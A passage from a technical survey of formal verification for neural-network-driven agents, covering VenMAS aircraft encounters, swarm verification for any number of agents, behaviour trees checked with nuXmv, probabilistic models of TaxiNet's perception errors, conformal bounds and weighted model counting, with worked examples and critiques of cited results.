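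The number of small programs helps to explain where the tool ran out of time. For three steps, the ownship property requires up to 16,384 programs, and the tool finished only for an initial height of −30 feet. The intruder property requires at most 128 for three steps, and the tool finished for every initial height. For four steps, the intruder property requires tens of thousands of programs and the ownship property more than a billion.

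The geometry may also matter. At 10, 50 and 90 feet, the intruder starts above the ownship and is climbing relative to it, so the gap grows by 10 feet per second even if neither pilot accelerates. The gap exceeds 100 feet after about one second from 90 feet, and after about five from 50 feet. At −30 feet, the intruder starts below the ownship, so the aircraft first have to pass through the same altitude. This is the most dangerous of the four encounters, and VenMAS could analyse only three seconds of it.

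Akintunde and colleagues explain that the programs become harder to solve because the number of non-linear elements grows rapidly with the number of steps, and that the many choices available to the agents make this worse. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023), an overview by one of VenMAS's developers, still describes scalability as the main challenge.

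Even a positive result in this study is weak evidence that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, but the property concerns only the vertical gap. After five steps, the aircraft are still 20 seconds from losing horizontal separation. A proof also covers only two accelerations per pilot, whereas VerticalCAS permits a continuous range for each advisory. It would take 25 steps to reach the point where the aircraft could collide, and the single program would then contain 2²⁵, or about 34 million, copies of the final state.

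## Longer runs, more agents and behaviour trees

VenMAS handles a fixed number of agents for a fixed number of steps, and each agent remembers only its local state. Later methods remove these limits, but each involves a trade-off.

### One check for every number of agents

Robot swarms vary in size, and a proof for ten robots does not cover eleven. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell verify systems that contain any number of copies of a single agent template. Each copy is structured like a VenMAS agent, with a neural network for perception and programmed rules for action.

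The method requires that an agent's next state depend only on its own state and action, the environment, and which actions occurred in that step. It cannot depend on who performed an action or how many agents did.

The test case is a game about guarding a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting if somebody else guards. If nobody guards, everyone loses 3. An agent dies at 0 points. A network takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent may guard or has to rest. One guard protects the colony as well as fifty do, so the game satisfies the restriction.

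Because the number of agents doesn't matter, a verifier can represent a crowd by recording only which states are occupied. Kouvaros and colleagues call this representation a zero-one agent, since each state holds either nobody or at least one agent. In the guarding game, the zero-one agent starts as {3} and becomes {1, 4} if some agents guard and others rest.

To verify a property of m agents, the researchers build an abstract system from those m agents, one zero-one agent for everybody else, and the environment. They prove three facts about it, each for any fixed number of steps:

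- The abstract system can imitate every real system with more than m agents.
- Some real system can imitate the abstract one. The crowd may split up at every step, but a large enough colony can match a limited number of splits.
- A larger real system can imitate a smaller one, because the extra agents can copy the others.

Suppose the property is that all m agents are alive after k steps in every possible run. If it holds in the abstract system, it holds in every system with more than m agents. If it fails in the abstract system, it also fails in some real system and in all larger ones. Checking the abstract system and the system with exactly m agents is therefore enough to determine whether the property holds for every size.

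If the property requires only that the m agents survive in some run, adding agents can make it true but never false. The verifier finds the smallest size n at which the real system can reproduce the abstract system's behaviour for k steps. If the property holds at n, it holds at every larger size, and if it fails at n, it fails at every size.

These checks are exact and make the problem decidable for any number of agents. They cover only properties that have a step limit and concern either all runs or some run, without mixing the two. Properties about what one group of agents can achieve against another remain future work, though VenMAS can express them for a fixed number of agents.

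Kouvaros and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of four ReLUs and used VenMAS for the individual checks. They asked whether two given agents can both be alive after k steps. This is possible at every colony size for k = 2, but only in colonies of three or more for k = 3, 4 and 5.

The rules of the game explain the failure. With two agents, one guards and drops to 1 point while the other rises to 4. They then swap roles, which leaves both with 2. In the third step a guard would drop to 0, and if neither guards, both die. Three agents can take turns, and their points then run

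(3, 3, 3) → (1, 4, 4) → (2, 2, 4) → (3, 3, 2) → (1, 4, 3) → (2, 2, 4).

The last state repeats an earlier one, so under the rules three agents could survive forever if the network always lets the right one guard. The method cannot prove this because it still checks only a limited number of steps.

Survival in every run fails after a single step, since all agents may choose to rest and lose their 3 points.

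Each check still takes as much computation as any other VenMAS query. A check with three agents and five steps took 133 seconds, and one with six agents and four steps exceeded the one-hour limit. The network in these tests had only one input, so the results give little indication of how the method would perform with realistic perception.

### Agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues verify agents controlled by recurrent networks. Such a network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. From an observation o and a hidden state h, it computes an action a and a new hidden state h′:

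r(o, h) = (a, h′)

An agent's hidden state lets its action depend on everything it has observed so far. For the verifier, the state of the system consists of the environment's state and every agent's hidden state. The networks choose the actions directly, so only the environment is programmed. Its rules must be piecewise linear and may be nondeterministic.

Properties are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens along every run, such as "the pole always stays up" or "the lander eventually reaches the pad and remains there". LTL cannot express that an agent can make something happen. Because of this restriction, one bad run is enough to refute a property, so the number of variables grows only linearly with the number of steps.

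For a property with a step limit, Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation, which carries ranges of values from each step to the next. One of their examples is a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
new z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z)

The ranges are 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, so z appears to rise by up to 1 per step. After three steps the upper bound is 3, which is too loose to prove that z is at most 2. z actually stays at 0, because y₁ never exceeds y₂. A MILP that covers all three steps accounts for this dependence between y₁ and y₂ and proves the property.

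The bounds still make the MILP easier to solve. They show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second ReLU is stable and needs no binary variable. The combined method is exact for piecewise linear systems.

### Proof and refutation over unlimited time

A finite search can settle some properties that have no step limit. A crash at step 7 refutes "always safe", and "eventually lands" is true if every run lands within 20 steps. Proving "always safe" and refuting "eventually lands" are harder because both concern runs that never end.

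Hosseini and colleagues try to refute the property "eventually lands" by searching for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without the lander having landed. The environment can then repeat the same choices forever, so the lander never lands. The hidden states must also match, since otherwise the agent might act differently the second time.

The algorithm printed in the paper for this search compares the sets of states possible at two different times and reports a lasso if the sets overlap. This test is too weak. Suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and rises by 1 at every step, so it always reaches 10. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the algorithm would report that the counter may never reach 10. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice.

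To prove "always safe", the tool looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. The proof about Vehicle's car rests on the same principle, but Hosseini and colleagues automate the search for the set in two ways:

- Starting from the initial states, the tool keeps adding the states that the next step can reach. If a step adds nothing new, the set is complete.
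- Starting from all conceivable states, the tool computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. Suppose a controller halves its error at every step and the error can never exceed 8. After three steps the error is at most 1, wherever the system started. If an error of 1 is safe, only the first few steps remain to be checked.

Both searches may reach their depth limit and return "unknown". No method can avoid this for every system, because recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines.

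Hosseini and colleagues also dispute the earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory. They object that it builds a discontinuous rounding function out of ReLUs, which are continuous. The objection is valid for rounding arbitrary real numbers, but the theorem still holds because the gaps between the possible tape values let a continuous function read the digits.

### Poles, pendulums and a lunar lander

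The experiments use standard reinforcement learning environments whose physics involves trigonometric functions. Hosseini and colleagues replace these functions with piecewise linear approximations, so each verdict applies to the approximated environment. Each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds.

In one environment, a cart has to balance a pole indefinitely while staying near the centre of its track. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons passed for all four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each, while one with a single layer of 16 failed all four. A single layer of 32 was much harder to verify, and two of its four runs reached the time limit. The printed formula limits the pole's angle on one side only, probably by mistake, so taken literally it would allow the pole to fall the other way.

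The property to check was that the pendulum eventually swings close to upright. Bound propagation could not settle any of these cases. The smallest network, with 10 neurons, performed worst. Checks with larger networks took between 2,156 seconds and the full time limit. Because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, any refutation is reliable only if the software looks for a single run that repeats a state, which the printed algorithm does not do.

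The speed comparison used the lunar lander and a network with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The property to verify was that the lander's tilt is below a given angle after a fixed number of steps. An older tool unrolls the recurrent network into a much larger feed-forward one. A 2023 method encodes the recurrent network directly as a MILP, and the new method adds bound propagation to this encoding. The table shows running times in seconds for the strictest angle.

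| Steps | Unrolled network | MILP alone | MILP with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Hosseini and colleagues' own figures show that, at ten steps, the new method is 3.5 times as fast as the best earlier method for this angle and about 4 times as fast for the other two. This is less than the improvement of about an order of magnitude that they describe for longer runs. The speed-up is larger only in the first few steps, where bound propagation alone gives the answer.

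The last environment has two or four agents that should spread out over as many landmarks. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether one agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps coming back to one, for limits of up to nine steps. Running times grew almost exponentially with the limit. According to the printed formulas, "reaches and stays" was true and "keeps coming back" was false. These results contradict each other, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the second property. In the paper's prose, the two names are the other way round, so the formulas were probably swapped.

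### Behaviour trees that call a network

A behaviour tree is a program that chooses actions by working through a tree of conditions and actions. Game developers invented the format for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists now use it too. At each clock signal, or tick, execution starts at the root. A leaf tests a condition or performs an action and returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order as long as they succeed, while a selector node does so as long as they fail.

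*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding et al., 2026) presents a tool of the same name for verifying such trees, including trees whose leaves call neural networks. The main example is a drone on a grid. The root of its tree is a selector with two children. The first is a sequence that checks whether the drone has reached its target and, if so, requests a new one. Otherwise, the second calls a neural network to choose the drone's direction. Between ticks, the environment moves the drone and, when necessary, picks any square as the new target.

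BehaVerify translates the tree, the environment and the properties into a model for the model checker nuXmv. It encodes a whole tick as one transition instead of using one for each visit to a node. In a test without networks, this reduced the time for a tree of 263 nodes from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds. A tree of 2,055 nodes took 2.24 seconds, while the node-by-node version took more than five minutes for 519 nodes.

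If every variable is a truth value, a choice from a list or a whole number in a limited range, the system has finitely many states. nuXmv can then decide exactly whether a property holds over unlimited time, and it returns "unknown" only if it runs out of time or memory. This guarantee requires limited ranges. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) notes that a behaviour tree with access to unlimited integers is as powerful as a Turing machine.

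### Replacing the network with a table

In table mode, BehaVerify runs the network on every possible combination of inputs and records the class it predicts for each. The model checker receives this table instead of the network. The table is exact for the given network, including the effects of floating-point rounding, because its entries come from running the network. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic ignore these effects.

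The number of rows is the product of the sizes of the input ranges. If input i can take rᵢ values, the table has

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

rows. The drone's network receives four coordinates, two for the drone and two for the target. On a 10-by-10 grid this gives 10⁴ = 10,000 rows, and on a 50-by-50 grid 50⁴ = 6,250,000. Doubling the side of the grid multiplies the table by 16.

Adding inputs is worse, because each one multiplies the number of rows in the table by the number of values it can take. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible 28-by-28 images with only black and white pixels, so no table could replace a network that detects stop signs. The number of neurons does not affect the number of rows.

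In 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues compared the table with a version that reproduces the network's arithmetic inside nuXmv, using a small grid. As the network grew from 100 to 300 neurons, the time to prove that the drone never hits an obstacle rose from 53 to 153 seconds with the arithmetic version, but stayed at about 0.07 seconds with the table.

### What BehaVerify proved about drones and aircraft

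The 2026 experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles and two networks, each with a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs. One network was correct on all its training data and the other on 99.95%. nuXmv proved in less than a second that neither network ever steers the drone into an obstacle.

The second property was that the drone always eventually reaches its target, unless the target lies inside an obstacle. nuXmv proved this for the perfect network in 9 seconds. For the other network, it took 33 seconds to find a counterexample in which the drone stops and never arrives. If the training data covered every pair of free squares (78 × 78 = 6,084 cases), an accuracy of 99.95% would mean about three wrong answers. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that this failure is hard to express as a query about the network alone, because it depends on how the network's answers, the tree and the drone's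 movements interact.

Proving that the drone avoids obstacles took 29 seconds on the 2025 paper's 50-by-50 grid. After an hour, the researchers stopped the unfinished check of whether the drone always reaches its target.

The same paper models a simplified version of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex. The tree uses the previous advisory to choose one of five networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. One test limited the five inputs to 51, 3, 3, 6 and 6 whole-number values, which gives 16,524 combinations, and nuXmv needed about five seconds. With 456,775 combinations, building the model took 115 seconds, and the researchers stopped the check after ten minutes. Five tables of this size have about 2.3 million rows in total, far fewer than the drone's 6.25 million, so the number of rows is an unreliable guide to difficulty.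 Serbinowska and colleagues suspect that having five tables affect the same variable adds complexity.

These tests reveal little about the safety of real aircraft. A proof for whole-number distances and speeds does not cover the values in between. Serbinowska and colleagues also built a model in which the aircraft move, and nuXmv proved that they are at least 200 feet apart at every check. But the checks are six seconds apart, positions are heavily rounded, and the aircraft change direction instantly. They call the model a proof of concept and warn that aircraft could collide undetected between two checks.

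### Writing the layers out instead

For inputs with too many values for a table, BehaVerify has symbolic modes that write each layer as piecewise linear definitions, much as the SMT encodings do. The numbers can be reals or fixed-length bit strings. None of the experiments in the 2026 paper use these modes.

With reals, the model has infinitely many states, so nuXmv must use its SMT-based commands. These handle LTL but not computation tree logic, the language of the drone's second property. The 2025 paper reports very poor performance in attempts to use reals.

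Fixed-length numbers keep the model finite but introduce rounding. In an example from the 2025 paper, numbers have six digits, three of them after the decimal point. To multiply 1.5 by 0.32, the model multiplies 1500 by 320 to get 480,000, then drops three digits to get 480, which represents 0.48. With four digits after the point, the product is 15,000 × 3,200 = 48,000,000, which does not fit in six digits. The user has to choose a length that prevents such overflows. Even then, the proof applies to the rounded arithmetic, which may give a different answer from the deployed network when two classes have almost equal scores.

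In 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues suggested another way to avoid huge tables. Each row of the table is a guarantee about a single input. A specialised network verifier could instead prove guarantees about whole regions of inputs, and nuXmv would receive only those guarantees. The work would be split much as Vehicle splits it between solver and prover.

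## Probabilistic model checking with neural perception

In VenMAS, one unlucky series of slips on the ice is enough to refute a property that almost always holds. Probabilistic model checking instead computes how likely a violation is. Its simplest model is a Markov chain, which lists a system's states and the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. A tool such as PRISM computes from this model the probability of ever reaching an error.

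A perception network doesn't fit directly into a Markov chain. It has too many possible inputs to list, and it always gives the same output for the same image, so it provides no probabilities for what happens next. Researchers have either kept the network unchanged and assigned probabilities to the agents' behaviour, or replaced the network with the probabilities of its mistakes.

### Stochastic games with a network as observer

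*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) defines a model in which two agents share an environment. Each agent has the same parts as a VenMAS agent, but its private states and percepts come from finite sets, and its transition function gives the probability of each next private state instead of fixing one. A network still computes the percept, here from the environment and both agents' private states.

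The environment's state is continuous, such as the exact positions of two cars, and changes deterministically in response to the agents' actions. Randomness therefore comes only from the private states and from agents who randomise their actions. Yan and colleagues note that their results extend to environments with finitely many random outcomes per step. The network adds no randomness, because it scores every percept and the model keeps only the highest-scoring one, regardless of the margin.

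"Concurrent" means that the agents choose at the same moment, which makes randomising useful. VenMAS's ownship property fails for the two pilots who are safe only if they go in opposite directions. But if the ownship chooses its direction by tossing a coin, it is safe with probability ½ whatever the intruder does. The intruder can keep that probability from exceeding ½ by tossing a coin too, so the value of the game is ½. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) shows how to solve a game of the same form with a small linear program.

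### Computing values over pieces of a continuous space

A ReLU classifier divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and every point in a region produces the same percept. This lets Yan and colleagues compute values for infinitely many states with finitely many calculations.

Suppose a car is x metres from an obstacle, and a network outputs "near" if x ≤ 1.3 and "far" otherwise. Each second the car moves 0.5 metres closer with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1, until it reaches the obstacle and stops. It earns 1 point for each second in which the output is "near", and each second counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. The calculation starts with a value of 0 everywhere and looks one more second ahead in each round:

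- After one round, "near" positions are worth 1 and "far" positions 0.
- After two rounds, "near" positions are worth 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. Positions between 1.3 and 1.8 are worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54, because a car there will probably be "near" a second later. Positions beyond 1.8 are still worth 0.

The boundary at 1.3 has led to another at 1.8, and the next round adds one at 2.3. All positions within a piece have the same value, so one calculation per piece is enough. In a game, that calculation is a linear program like the one for the two pilots. Yan and colleagues prove that the values converge to the true value of the game if the rewards are constant on each piece and the environment's movement meets certain conditions. With ReLU networks and movement that is piecewise linear and invertible, the boundaries of the pieces stay flat.

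They tested this on two cars in a square 4 units wide with two parking spots. One car tries to park and the other tries to crash into it. If both are heading for the same spot and the first car sees that its rival is closer, it picks one of the two spots again at random. The program converged after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. Each car's position ended up on an 8-by-8 grid, because half-unit moves turn boundaries at whole numbers into boundaries at half units.

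Those whole-number boundaries came from a simple linear classifier. Yan and colleagues also trained a network with ten ReLUs for the same task and drew its regions, but they did not use it in the timed run. The network's irregular boundaries would probably have produced many more pieces, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the method performs with neural perception.

The result is also an expected reward, not the probability of a crash. It covers unlimited time, but only because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight. The penalty for a crash is 1,000 points if it happens now and about 6 if it happens ten steps later. In one position, the first car cannot reach its spot without crashing, and its best strategy is to delay the crash. As with VenMAS, the strategies may also depend on details that an agent's network does not output, so real agents may be unable to follow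 them.

### Two pilots who want to stay apart

In a second paper on these games, Yan and colleagues return to the two aircraft that were studied without probabilities using VenMAS. VenMAS was used to check what the ownship can achieve against an intruder who might do anything. Yan and colleagues instead assume that each pilot pursues their own aims, which may coincide, and look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither pilot can do better by changing only their own.

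The private state is the pilot's trust in the collision-avoidance system, from 1 to 4. A pilot can follow the advisory by choosing one of two accelerations, or ignore it and not accelerate. Following the advisory raises trust by one level with probability 1 − ε, and ignoring it lowers trust by one level with the same probability.

The solution method starts from one exact state, runs the networks, and builds a tree of every state that could follow, without dividing the space into regions. It works with any type of network because the solver never receives the network's equations. But the result covers a single starting point, whereas VenMAS covered every starting height within 2 feet of the chosen one. The tree also grows quickly. With ε = 0.1 for one pilot and 0.2 for the other, it had 251 states for a horizon of two seconds, 3,174 for three and 36,639 for four. The four-second tree took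 25 minutes to build.

When both pilots are rewarded for a larger vertical gap, they get more than 100 feet apart sooner than a pilot can when the intruder is hostile. This guarantee is weaker than the one VenMAS gives, because it depends on the other pilot's cooperation.

A second set of rewards adds trust and fuel. Starting 50 feet apart, the aircraft reach gaps of 82, 123 and 199 feet after two, three and four seconds. The first figure is easy to check. The gap is already growing by 10 feet per second, and if both pilots accelerate apart at 3 feet per second squared, it becomes

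50 + 10 × 2 + ½ × 6 × 2² = 82 feet.

These gaps are the same for every ε that Yan and colleagues tried. Trust changes the pilots' rewards but not the accelerations available to them, so the probabilities have little effect on the flight. In one strategy with a four-second horizon, the ownship ignores an advisory to save fuel, which lowers its trust from 4 to 3 with probability 0.9. The study does not compute the probability of a collision.

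Finding a good equilibrium is also difficult. The usual method solves the last step first and works backwards, picking the equilibrium with the highest total reward at each step. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a late choice can give the two players rewards of (0, 8) or (5, 2). The method picks (0, 8) because its total is higher, but the first player would get nothing and so avoids that choice, which can leave the total arbitrarily low. Picking (5, 2) would have given a total of 7. Their improved algorithm repeatedly re-optimises one path through the tree and never lowers the total, but it may still miss the best equilibrium.

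### Replacing the network with its error rates

The alternative is to test the network, count its mistakes, and put the error rates into a Markov chain. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle with probability 0.05 on each look, and a vehicle gets three looks before it is too late to brake. The chain counts the misses so far. Each look adds one with probability 0.05 and otherwise ends in safety, so the probability of three misses is

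0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. The detector could have ten neurons or ten billion, since the chain contains only its error rate.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, then counted how often TaxiNet confused them on 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, the counts give these probabilities:

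| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

In each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true state, the controller picks an action from that estimate, and the aircraft moves. Take an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight. TaxiNet places it on the line with probability 0.842, to the left with 0.010 and to the right with 0.148. The controller goes straight if both estimates are correct, or if they cancel out, as when the aircraft seems to be right of the line but pointing left. The probability of going straight is therefore

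0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 ≈ 0.61.

The controller turns right with probability 0.27, leaving the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. From there, the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, and in the model this second turn exceeds the permitted angle of 35 degrees. The probability of this failure after two decisions is therefore already about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. Part of that probability arises because a single turn in the model moves the aircraft a whole class to the side.

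PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30. Its answer is exact for the Markov chain, but the error rates in the chain are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. Computing these was much slower, and they could not get beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours.

The intervals also leave out every mistake that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the chain assigns this mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/2,101, or about 0.14%.

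### When one mistake makes the next more likely

The calculation for three looks assumed that the misses are independent. Suppose instead that one approach in ten takes place in fog. In fog the detector misses half the time, and in clear air it never misses. Its overall miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, but the probability of three misses is now

0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125,

or 1 in 80, a hundred times the earlier figure. If the misses came from obstacles of a colour that the detector never recognises, one miss would guarantee the next two, and the probability would be 0.05. A miss rate of 0.05 per look is compatible with any probability of three misses between 0 and 0.05. Counting mistakes on separate images can't narrow this down. It takes sequences of images from real approaches, or separate counts for each condition.

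The taxiing model makes the same assumption whenever it draws a new estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires a fixed distribution of images and a test set of independent samples from it. They also treat errors in distance and heading as independent of each other, though they note that joint counts would be more precise.

The assumption matters most for the safety guard, which inspects TaxiNet's internal values and rejects suspicious images. It accepts 82.1% of the images, and on those TaxiNet's accuracy for the heading rises from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row. With a limit of three, the probability of aborting at any one decision in the model is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But a dirty lens would spoil all three pictures, so the paper's finding that the system rarely aborts depends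 on rejections being independent.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured one such dependence in the same system. TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly on 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones, so they built a separate chain for each lighting condition. They compared these with a pooled chain that redraws the lighting at every step. The table gives the probability of straying too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps. It is the worst case over all starting conditions that give the aircraft at least a 90% probability of being on the line and pointing straight.

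| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Separate chains correct this only for the conditions the modeller has separated. Even on a bright day, a smear on the lens would make errors persist in a way that the bright-day chain does not represent.

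Watson and colleagues also simulated a model racing car. The conditions here were types of track segment rather than light, and each type had its own chain. The worst-case failure probability was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. The simulated controller is always given the type of segment the car is on, which a real controller would have to determine.

### Conditions that change in an unknown order

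Nobody can predict the order in which sunlight and shade will alternate. Watson and colleagues handle this by treating the order as nondeterministic while keeping the probabilities within each stretch. They look for a condition on the probabilities of the system's states that holds again after any stretch without a failure. If every type of stretch fails with a probability of at most ε whenever it starts under that condition, then k stretches in any order fail with a probability of at most

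1 − (1 − ε)^k.

They illustrate the method with two states, from which a stretch fails with probability 0.2 and 0.1. The condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start has probability 0.7 in the riskier state, which gives

ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

The paper gives a limit of 0.15 and reports that the SMT solver Z3 confirmed it, but this start violates that limit. With 0.17 instead, the bound for five stretches is 61%. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives loose bounds, and it becomes uninformative on long journeys unless ε is very small.

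### Conformal bounds on perception error

Conformal prediction also uses test data to bound how large an error is likely to be, without needing a probability for every possible mistake. Suppose an engineer measures a network's distance error on 99 test images and sorts the results. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest test error. The engineer does not need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed. The 95% is an average over possible test sets, so the bound from a particular set may hold less often.

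A verifier can then let the network's estimate differ from the truth by any amount up to the bound, much as the proof about Vehicle's car allows for any sensor error up to 0.25 metres. The safety proof applies to every run in which all errors stay within the bound. If each look exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 5%, three looks all stay within it with a probability of at least 85%, however the errors depend on one another. Over 20 looks, the 5% chances add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee. To reach 95% over 20 looks, each look must stay within the bound with a probability of at least 99.75%, which takes at least 399 test images.

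A single bound for all situations can be misleading, because the controller's own actions determine which situations arise. If errors are larger far from the centre line, they will exceed the bound more than 5% of the time when an aircraft has drifted there. State-dependent bounds address this by using separate test data for different parts of the state space. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests including such bounds, and the conditions under which they should hold, in the specification of the interface between perception and symbolic reasoning.

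Zheng and colleagues caution that such a specification records assumptions and is not a guarantee. They recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. To do that, it has to detect images unlike its test data, and autoencoders proved unreliable at this.

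## Probabilistic logic over network outputs

Some systems use a network's output probabilities to compute the probability that a logical formula is true. If a network gives "red light" a probability of 0.6, such a system calculates with 0.6 instead of rounding it to "yes". By contrast, the stochastic games of Yan and colleagues keep only a network's highest-scoring output, and the Markov chains for TaxiNet replace the network with its error rates.

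*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) shows that many systems of this kind do the same calculation. These include DeepProbLog and NeurASP, two languages for logic programs that call neural networks. The logic determines which combinations of symbols satisfy a formula, the network gives each combination a weight, and the system adds up the weights of the combinations that satisfy the formula.

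Manginas and colleagues ask how much a slight change to the image can affect the resulting probability. For an image x and a permitted change ε, they want the smallest and largest values of p(y | x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where y is the system's output. In their driving example, y is the statement that both driving rules hold, and an image counts as robust if the smallest probability is above 0.5.

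### The weighted model count

An assignment makes every symbol either true or false, and the assignments that make a formula φ true are its models. If p(v) is the probability that symbol v is true, the weighted model count of φ is

WMC(φ) = Σ over models ω of φ: [ Π over v true in ω: p(v) ] · [ Π over v false in ω: (1 − p(v)) ]

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the symbols are independent. The driving example has four symbols and two rules:

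(red light ∨ car in front) ⇒ brake
accelerate ⇔ ¬brake

Five of the 16 assignments satisfy both rules. Manginas and colleagues use the probabilities 0.3 for "accelerate", 0.7 for "brake", 0.6 for "red light" and 0.8 for "car in front". The table gives the weight of each of these five assignments under two interpretations of the probabilities.

| Action | Red light | Car in front | All four symbols independent | Brake or accelerate as one choice |
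|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | yes | yes | 0.2352 | 0.336 |
| Brake | yes | no | 0.0588 | 0.084 |
| Brake | no | yes | 0.1568 | 0.224 |
| Brake | no | no | 0.0392 | 0.056 |
| Accelerate | no | no | 0.0072 | 0.024 |
| Total | | | 0.4972 | 0.724 |

The totals differ because, under the independent reading, braking and accelerating are separate random events. The probability of doing both is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability of doing neither is also 0.21. The second rule forbids these two outcomes. If the two probabilities describe a single choice, they add up to 1 and these outcomes cannot occur.

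Manginas and colleagues use the second reading. Their formal definition, applied literally to four symbols, gives 0.4972, but the circuit in their paper computes 0.724. The second reading fits their action selector, which ends in a softmax over the two actions. It also matches common practice, since a network in DeepProbLog returns one distribution over all its possible outcomes, as *DeepSWIP* (2026) explains. The choice of reading affects the verdict, because only 0.724 is above the threshold of 0.5.

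"Red light" and "car in front" remain independent under both readings, which is questionable because cars tend to stop at red lights. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the probability that neither is present is 0.08 under independence, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 depending on how the two are related. The probability that the rules hold could therefore be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.76, even if the action is independent of both.

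### Compiling the rules into a circuit

Listing the models takes too long for larger formulas, since 50 symbols have about 10¹⁵ assignments. Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula once, in a form that gives the weighted model count in a single pass for any probabilities. Manginas and colleagues compile to a sentential decision diagram, a graph of "and" and "or" nodes with symbols and negated symbols at its leaves. After simplification, the driving rules become

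brake OR (accelerate AND NOT car in front AND NOT red light)

To turn this into an arithmetic circuit, they replace "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition, and the negation of a symbol with 1 minus its probability. If a, b, c and r are the probabilities of "accelerate", "brake", "car in front" and "red light", the circuit computes

p = b + a(1 − c)(1 − r) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.724.

These replacements would give wrong answers for most formulas. For "red light or car in front", addition gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, because it double-counts the case where both are true. A compiler avoids this by making the alternatives exclusive. "Red light, or no red light and a car" gives the correct answer, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Multiplication requires that the parts of an "and" share no symbols. In the driving circuit, addition is correct because the car cannot brake and accelerate at once.

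Compilation can take a long time, and the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. But the rules are the same for every image, so the system needs to compile them only once.

### Why the extremes lie at the corners

Suppose a verifier has found a range for each network output, for example that b lies between 0.6 and 0.9 for every permitted change to the image. The next step is to find the circuit's smallest and largest values over these ranges. With n probabilities, the ranges form an n-dimensional box.

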